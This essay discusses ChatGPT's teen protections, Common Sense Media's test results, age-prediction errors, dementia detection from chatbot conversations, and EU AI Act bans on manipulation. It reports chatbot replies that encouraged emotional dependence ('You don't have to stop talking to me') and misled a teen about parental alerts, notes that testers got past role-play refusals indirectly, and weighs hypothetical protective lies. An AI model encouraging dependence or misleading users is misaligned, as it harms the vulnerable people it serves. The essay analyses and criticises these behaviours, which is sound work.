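The August launch brought stricter rules about relationships. Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI's head of youth and families said it also shouldn't call itself a friend (Constantin, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, 2026). The updated principles also rule out first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic.

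A content filter reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting. Study Mode responds to homework with hints and questions instead of solutions, and ChatGPT suggests using it when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. A parent who links her account to her child's can also schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode, and Quiet Hours, when the child can't use ChatGPT.

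OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations. The parent may get an alert if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, or if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

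### More protection or more licence

Leo, who is fifteen, asks ChatGPT to write a history essay that is due tomorrow. OpenAI's software has correctly guessed that he is under 18. ChatGPT could offer to work through the essay with him in Study Mode. Or OpenAI could have it tell him, falsely, that his teacher's software will detect every word ChatGPT writes. That would be an instrumental lie, told for the sake of his education, and it might work better than offering Study Mode.

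A guess that a user is immature can be a reason to protect him more, because he is easier to mislead or upset. But a company could also treat it as a licence to manipulate him more, on the grounds that a fifteen-year-old has a weaker claim against manipulation than an adult or, on a simple threshold view, no claim at all.

OpenAI's rules are almost entirely protective. The rule against implied feelings protects Leo from manipulation more than it protects Maya, although none of the views about thresholds and degrees gives him a stronger claim to protection. The difference makes sense if how well a method works on someone also matters. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes Jenny Radesky, the pediatrician who studied tablets and tantrums and now advises the testers. She says teenagers are more sensitive to chatbots that seem to have feelings,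 because feeling understood is "powerfully rewarding" at their age. But a chatbot that falsely implies it enjoys someone's company can mislead adults too, so it is hard to see why this protection should end at 18.

None of the four commitments permits ChatGPT to lie to teenagers, and OpenAI says the rest of the Model Spec still applies to them. Someone who read only the first commitment, though, could use it to defend a lie that kept a teenager safe. The commitment to transparency counts against that reading, but OpenAI would do better to say outright that safety does not justify deceiving teenagers.

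| Feature | What it does to Leo | Does he know? |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Protects him by withholding material | Broadly, from the introduction for new teen users |
| No romance or implied feelings | Protects him by removing a means of manipulation | He doesn't need to |
| Study Mode and homework reminders | Steer him towards doing the work | Yes |
| Break reminders | Steer him away from the screen | Yes |
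| Suggested opening questions about studying | Steer him mildly | He sees them, but perhaps not why |
| Quiet Hours | Control when he can use ChatGPT | Yes, a message says that his parent set them |
| Parental alerts | Bring in an adult | He knows about the link, but perhaps not what triggers an alert |

The suggested questions come closest to steering Leo without telling him. They favour studying, much as Klenk's cafeteria manager puts the salad at the front, and he may not realise that OpenAI chose them because of his age. But he can type something else, so their influence is very slight. The content filter could mislead him more seriously if ChatGPT left something out of an answer and presented the rest as complete. ChatGPT could avoid this by saying that it has left something out.

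Common Sense Media recorded a more troubling reply, in which ChatGPT told a tester using a sixteen-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send an alert. But a teenager who concluded that her parents wouldn't find out might confide things she would otherwise have kept to herself. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted her to have that false belief, in which case the reply is misleading but nobody has deceived her. If OpenAI left the reply in place because it keeps teenagers talking, the company would be deceiving them, even if talking did them good.

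### What 4,000 prompts showed

Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch and half after, and published the results in October 2026. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Some protections worked. Psychiatrists had judged 201 of the test prompts serious enough to need a crisis resource. ChatGPT encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in 94% of its replies to these prompts, up from 87% before the launch. It also refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, but testers could still start role-play indirectly. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as the tester's partner.

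The rule about feelings seems to have had little effect. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most of the replies were much the same before and after the launch. When asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT said "Probably deep blue", which is fairly harmless. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This reply is worse because it weakens her friends' advice and so works against OpenAI's commitment to offline relationships. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person was the problem, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

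OpenAI also lets teenagers turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky warned at the launch that this might conflict with the rule, since a warm voice can affect a teenager whatever the chatbot says about itself. They are right that banning certain sentences can't remove all of the influence.

The study features were easy to refuse. During Study Hours, a thirteen-year-old's account got a "Show me the answer" button in 43% of replies. A teenager could also leave Study Mode by deleting the "@study" that ChatGPT had put at the start of his message. When Study Mode was off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of the tests, but ChatGPT then did the homework in all 80 of them.

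Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to remove the button from Study Mode. That would probably get more homework done honestly, but the button lets Leo decline Study Mode. If his mother thinks he can't be trusted with the button, she should be able to disable it and tell him so. He could then argue with her about it, which he couldn't do if he were told a lie about his teacher's software.

The parental alerts matter more because someone could die if they fail. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four teenagers who described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert.

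Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of the testing on that subject, though neither alert gave the time of the conversation. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one conversation is.

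When OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors, it said that alerts can't begin until about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It has since added the delay to a help page. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion and replied that it had linked some of its accounts for longer than that, but it did not say how many. The accounts that produced alerts had existed for weeks, so the delay may explain part of the difference that the testers attributed to the accounts' history. Even so, a parent who links accounts because of an immediate worry will expect alerts to cover that night's conversation.

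ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its replies to the 201 serious prompts before the launch and in 23% after it. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen version may not have caused the drop.

Weak protections can also mislead parents. Robbie Torney, who runs the non-profit's work on AI, says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that parents who believe the announcements will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. A parent who relies on these alerts may ask her son fewer questions, so unreliable alerts could leave him less safe than no alerts at all.

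### When a third of the flagged users are adults

All of these protections depend on OpenAI knowing that a user is a teenager. Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some testers said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. A week may be too short for software that looks at patterns over time. But a user's statement that she is 13 is a very clear sign, and OpenAI could act on it without any prediction.

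The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the software had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the software would class about 12 million of them as adults.

The software sometimes mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version and quotes one user who would rather delete the account than send a selfie. Complaints like these don't establish how often the mistake happens.

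An example with invented numbers shows why the rate matters. Of 10,000 accounts, 1,000 belong to minors. The software correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as under 18 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

A third of the people flagged are adults, even though the software is right about 95% of adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. If OpenAI were more cautious and also flagged more of the doubtful cases, a larger share of those flagged would be adults. It might flag 950 minors and 900 adults, reaching 50 more minors but misclassifying 450 more adults.

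A content filter is a minor inconvenience for most of those adults. ChatGPT may refuse to join Maya in a violent role-play, but OpenAI has emailed her about the change and she can reverse it with a selfie. The filter is a bigger problem for someone who has no ID or doesn't trust Persona with her face. Protections that involve people outside the chat could do more harm. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that if it couldn't reach the parent of a teenager in acute distress, it might involve law enforcement in rare emergencies. A distressed adult misclassified as a teenager might then have to deal with the police.

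The 100 minors the software misses do not get the filter, and a few of them could come to serious harm. OpenAI can therefore reasonably treat users whose age is in doubt as minors when deciding who gets the filter.

Suppose ChatGPT told every user it had flagged as under 18 that teachers' software detects every word it writes. It would be lying to 450 adults, and nobody could excuse that by calling them immature. Maya might stop using ChatGPT to tidy up her job applications, for fear that employers have the same software. No email would tell her about the lie, and she couldn't appeal against it while she believed it. A selfie would get her out of the teen version, but she would still believe the lie. The 100 minors ChatGPT failed to flag would lose very little by hearing the truth.

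So if OpenAI ever permitted such lies, it would have to treat users of uncertain age as adults, even though its filter treats them as minors. OpenAI couldn't safely use the same guess for both purposes.

A correct guess wouldn't justify the lie either. OpenAI would know that Leo is probably under 18, but not whether he can understand why copying an essay is a bad idea. ChatGPT or his mother could find out by asking him.

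### Thirteen and seventeen

OpenAI uses a single age cutoff of 18, and Common Sense Media could detect no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to users of 13 and 17. This suits neither age very well. After the launch, replies to the same mental-health prompts rose from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level, which is hard for a frightened thirteen-year-old to follow. A seventeen-year-old gets the same restrictions as a thirteen-year-old, and may lose them, the parental link and the alerts all at once on turning 18.

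Children gain authority over one part of life at a time, so graded treatment would suit them better. ChatGPT could use simpler words with a thirteen-year-old and remind her to take breaks more often. It could let a seventeen-year-old decide more of his own settings, and ask him before he turns eighteen which protections he wants to keep. It could do all this and still be as truthful with the younger child as with the older one.

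If teenagers have given their real ages, OpenAI can treat younger and older ones differently without learning anything new about them. Common Sense Media recommends a modest version of this, in which the reading level matches the age on the account. Treating them differently is much harder to justify when OpenAI has to guess their ages. To tell 13 from 17, the software would probably have to look more closely at what people say about their bodies, friends and schoolwork, and it would still make mistakes at each new age boundary.

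Adults would bear much of this loss of privacy. OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. But in the invented example, the software must examine 9,000 adults to find 1,000 minors, and adults who want to avoid this must show Persona their face or an ID. It seems best to vary protections by the age a user has given, and to use guesses only to decide whether a user is under 18.

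Anthropic's chatbot Claude is meant for adults, but it sometimes checks a user's age during conversations. Common Sense Media (2026) found that these checks were inconsistent and that users could avoid them by starting a new chat. In principle, a check within one conversation needs less information about a person than a prediction based on months of use, but a thirteen-year-old can avoid it in seconds. If Claude mistakes her for an adult, it could give her answers that are too detailed or too mature. The mistake shouldn't affect whether those answers are true, because Anthropic's rule against lying doesn't depend on a user's age.

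## A chatbot that notices signs of dementia

Frank is 76, lives alone in Cork and types to a chatbot most days about recipes, bills and football. In September he asks it how to relight his boiler. Over the next six weeks he asks five more times, never mentioning that he has asked before. He starts an email to his brother and twice loses track of who it is for. In October he asks for help sending €900 to a roofer he has never met.

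A neighbour who heard all this might wonder whether Frank was developing dementia. The company behind the chatbot has all of it on record and could use software to look for such signs, much as OpenAI uses software to look for signs that a user is young. But OpenAI can correct a wrong guess about someone's age by checking an ID, and there is no equivalent document to show that a person's memory is sound.

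### What software can tell from speech and writing

Alzheimer's disease often affects speech early. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people pause more, struggle to find words, repeat themselves and use a smaller vocabulary. Software can measure all of this in a recording. Typed messages still show the repetition and the smaller vocabulary, but not the pauses unless the app also times the keystrokes. A chatbot company has an advantage over a clinic because it can compare a user's messages in October with those from March, so someone who has always been vague would not look ill.

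No company appears to have announced a consumer chatbot that looks for dementia in this way. The evidence comes from research projects, which have mostly tested people in a single session rather than over weeks of ordinary chat.

*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Frank's situation. The researchers first asked 153 Americans aged 55 and over, "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?" and 53 said yes. A chatbot then interviewed them in writing about subjects such as school, work and friendships. The best method, which used one of Google's Gemini models, correctly predicted this answer for 74% of the 31 people in the final test.

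That is 23 people. A program that always guessed "no" would have been right about 20, though it would have missed everyone who said yes. Some interview questions also asked directly about problems with concentration or driving, so the model could partly rely on people's own complaints. The model also predicted only what people believed about themselves, which is a poor guide to dementia because many people who have it don't notice.

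Cui and colleagues, three of whom work for the phone maker Oppo, tested their software on recordings of people whose cognitive condition was known. It correctly classified 89% of English speakers who described a standard picture of children stealing cookies. This test was fairly easy because each speaker either had Alzheimer's disease or was healthy. The researchers also recorded 166 people at two Beijing hospitals, where the software had to distinguish mild impairment from both normal cognition and dementia. Its accuracy there ranged from 51% to 64%, depending on what people were asked to talk about. It did best when they spoke for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, which is the task most like a chat. Accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers trained the software on several sets of recordings and combined its results from four tasks.

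A general-purpose Gemini model, given only instructions and a few examples, classified 64% of the English speakers correctly. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot that can write a good email to Frank's brother can't necessarily tell whether Frank is ill.

A British study may soon show what software can learn from talking to the same people for months. *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care* (Serban, 2026) describes a service that talks to people with dementia in homes fitted with sensors and analyses their speech for signs of decline. Recruitment began in August 2026. The participants joined a research project and already have dementia, so the results will be of little use for judging how well software could detect dementia in somebody like Frank.

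### Six false alarms for every true one

Suppose a company runs a test on 10,000 users, of whom 200 have dementia. The test flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. It therefore flags 160 people with dementia and 980 without, and misses the other 40 who have it. About six out of every seven people it flags do not have dementia.

If people were tested twice and the second test made its mistakes independently of the first, 128 people with dementia and 98 others would fail both, so most of the flags would be right. But many of the mistakes would recur. A woman who writes in her third language uses a small vocabulary every week. Depression can make someone slow and forgetful for months, and a man who is up every night with a sick wife will be tired for both tests. Frank may keep asking about the boiler because that is easier than scrolling back, or he may share his account with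 his sister.

Doctors have some of these problems too. Gautam and colleagues point out that education and culture can affect scores on the short memory tests doctors use. But a doctor can ask Frank how he is sleeping and order a blood test.

Even a correct flag wouldn't show that Frank lacks the capacity to decide about the roofer. Someone would have to find out whether he understands what the €900 is for and can weigh the risk that the roofer will disappear with it. People who can hold a typed conversation are likely to be in the earlier stages, when they can still make many decisions for themselves.

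### Whether to look at all

The best argument for looking is that nobody else may be able to notice. Frank's brother rings on Sundays, when Frank is usually on good form. Only the chatbot company has a record of the six questions about the boiler, or of the day Frank asked at noon and again at two whether he should take his blood pressure tablet. If his decline goes unnoticed, he could lose his savings to a fraudster or take a double dose. An early diagnosis would also give him time to choose who will manage his money, and to say, as Joan did, how he wants others to treat him later.

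This is a strong argument that somebody should notice, but a weaker one for giving the job to a company he asked only for help with a boiler. The company would be using his questions to make a medical guess he never requested. That guess could leak, or the company could be tempted to sell it to an insurer. A list of 1,140 people who are probably old and possibly confused, made to protect them from fraud, would also be worth a good deal to fraudsters.

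A wrong flag could also do harm if other people heard about it. Frank's brother might start treating every forgotten name as a symptom. If Frank knew that the company was counting his repeated questions, he might stop asking them, and without the answer his house would be cold.

People can avoid most of these problems by choosing to take a test. *MemScreen* (Singh-Manoux, 2025) reports on a self-administered smartphone test that detected mild cognitive impairment better than two traditional tests. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) expresses hope that language analysis could become a routine part of check-ups, once researchers have tried it in more languages and compared it with established biological signs of disease. But silent monitoring is supposed to help people who don't suspect anything is wrong, and they have little reason to download a memory test.

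### Looking inside people

Privacy law could deal with leaks and sales, but some people would object to the score even if it stayed on a secure computer. *Politics, Big Data and Opacity Respect* (2020) gives a reason for this objection, building on opacity respect, Ian Carter's idea that we shouldn't measure people's abilities once they pass a minimum. An algorithm with enough data could rank people by how well they judge their own interests, but everybody has an interest in being able to hide parts of themselves and keep some outward dignity. Governments and other political actors therefore have special reason not to use algorithms to "look inside" us.

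This may not apply to companies. A democratic government is supposed to treat its citizens as equals, and they can't easily leave, whereas a chatbot company makes no promise of equal treatment and Frank can close his account. Businesses also routinely assess people's abilities without insulting them. A driving instructor, for example, has to judge how well her pupils drive in order to teach them.

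But people's interest in their dignity doesn't depend on who assesses them. If Frank would be humiliated to learn that a government department had scored his mental abilities, he would hardly feel better if an app had done it. He might feel worse, since he has told the app things he would never put on a form. The driving instructor's pupils, however, know that she is judging them and came to her for that purpose. So the argument seems to extend to companies that measure people secretly, but not to tests that people ask for or expect.

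As a defender of monitoring could point out, opacity respect protects only people above the minimum, and dementia can take someone below it. But the company would have to score 9,800 people without dementia to find the 200 with it, and many of the 200 would still be above the minimum for most of their decisions.

Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, interprets Carter's idea less strictly. Bennett is discussing whether a state may make criminals take drugs that alter their behaviour, and argues that respect, like tact, allows us to know how people's abilities differ as long as we don't act on that knowledge. On this reading, a company could calculate Frank's score as long as it did nothing with it. That is too lenient, because a score that nobody may use has no purpose and could still leak.

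The comparison with tact is more useful. When Frank asks a tactful friend the same question for the third time, the friend answers it. Neither the friend nor a chatbot needs a theory about Frank's brain to do that. But a good friend would not stay silent out of tact while Frank sent €900 to a crook.

### From plainer words to a lie

A chatbot company could respond to Frank's behaviour in several ways, some much more intrusive than others. The more intrusive ones need better evidence and clearer permission.

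| Response | Evidence needed | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use simpler wording | One muddled exchange | None, if he can ask for more detail |
| Repeat information | He has asked again | None |
| Check before a payment | The payment is unusual | His agreement when he sets up payments |
| Tell him about the pattern | Several examples that he can look at himself | Preferably his earlier agreement to hear such things |
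| Alert someone he has chosen | A specific danger, or a pattern he agreed should trigger an alert | His own, given in advance and naming the person |
| Deceive him | Knowledge of how he copes with the truth, which a score can't supply | More than a company can get from a settings page |

The company can do the first two without guessing that anyone has dementia. The woman writing in her third language may also appreciate simpler wording, but the answers she gets should still include everything that matters, such as a medicine's side effects.

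The company could also check payments without guessing who has dementia. It could ask everyone who sends a large sum to a stranger whether they have seen the work or rung the firm on a number they found themselves. This would protect the 40 people the test misses, and wouldn't single out the 980 it wrongly flags. If Frank answers sensibly and still wants to pay, the decision is his.

Telling Frank is harder to do well. The message "You may have dementia" would alarm six people who don't have dementia for every one who does. The chatbot could instead say, "You've asked about the boiler six times since September. Shall I keep the steps at the top of the screen?" Frank can check whether this is true and decide what to make of it. If it worries him, the chatbot can suggest that he see his doctor and mention that poor sleep, low mood and some medicines also affect memory. A company should not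 calculate a score for Frank if it would be too embarrassed to tell him about it.

An alert to his brother is a bigger step, because Frank can't take it back. He should choose the contact while he is well, and say what should trigger an alert. He might want his brother to hear about large payments but not about repeated questions. He should also get a copy of every alert. He may have forgotten the arrangement by then, and the copy would remind him of it and give him a chance to cancel it. It also gives him some protection if the relative he chose is after his money.

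The company could also stop the payment with a lie, such as "Your bank has blocked this roofer," which might save Frank €900. An honest warning, such as "This looks like a common scam, and here is why," might also save it, and nothing in Frank's messages suggests that he couldn't follow the explanation. A carer who lies to a widow about her husband has at least seen how the truth affects her, whereas the company would have only a score. If it lied to everyone with a high score, most of the people it deceived would not have dementia.

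### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence, and companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies when four things are true:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses the system.
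2. The system uses one of these techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to be.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires a substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But it doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, since the people it protects may already find such decisions difficult.

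*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left both of these bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the older bans continued without a break.

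The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the two bans. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the bans (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The Commission takes exploiting a vulnerability to mean making use of it in a way that harms the person or someone else. Age covers children under 18 and older people whose mental abilities have declined, even if they don't have dementia. Disability includes long-term mental and intellectual impairments, so it would presumably cover dementia. The Commission's examples include a system that aims scams at older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and a mental health chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities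 to buy expensive medical products. A company that used Frank's score to sell him insurance he didn't need would be doing something similar to both.

Using the score to protect Frank would be different. The Commission says that a bank's AI system may take a client's age into account if its purpose is to protect vulnerable clients and it complies with other laws. Those laws include data protection rules, which treat health information as especially sensitive. So the AI Act's two bans probably wouldn't stop a company from guessing that Frank has dementia, but data protection law might.

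The ban applies to a system that causes serious harm even if its maker meant well. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise. They also mention an assistive robot that forces older people into activities against their will and badly damages their mental health. In judging whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it builds up over time and how vulnerable the person is. A harm that would be minor for most people may therefore be significant for Frank.

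But the ban doesn't apply if the influence does no significant harm, however manipulative the method. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Some users feel stressed and unwell for a while, but the benefit to their health outweighs this. The Commission adds that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits". This is odd, because subliminal techniques work by being hidden. The Commission also doesn't say that the users agreed to them, although it treats consent as important elsewhere in the guidelines, for instance when doctors use such techniques to treat a mental illness.

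The Commission says the bans are meant to protect people's autonomy as well as their well-being. But the harm condition leaves autonomy unprotected whenever the manipulation helps the person or does them no serious harm. Suppose a chatbot tells Frank every morning that his doctor is checking whether he has taken his blood pressure tablet. The doctor isn't, but Frank takes the tablet and his health improves. The ban on deceptive techniques would probably not cover this. It might if Frank became so afraid of being watched that he stopped sleeping, but his family and his doctor would first have to discover what the chatbot had been telling him.
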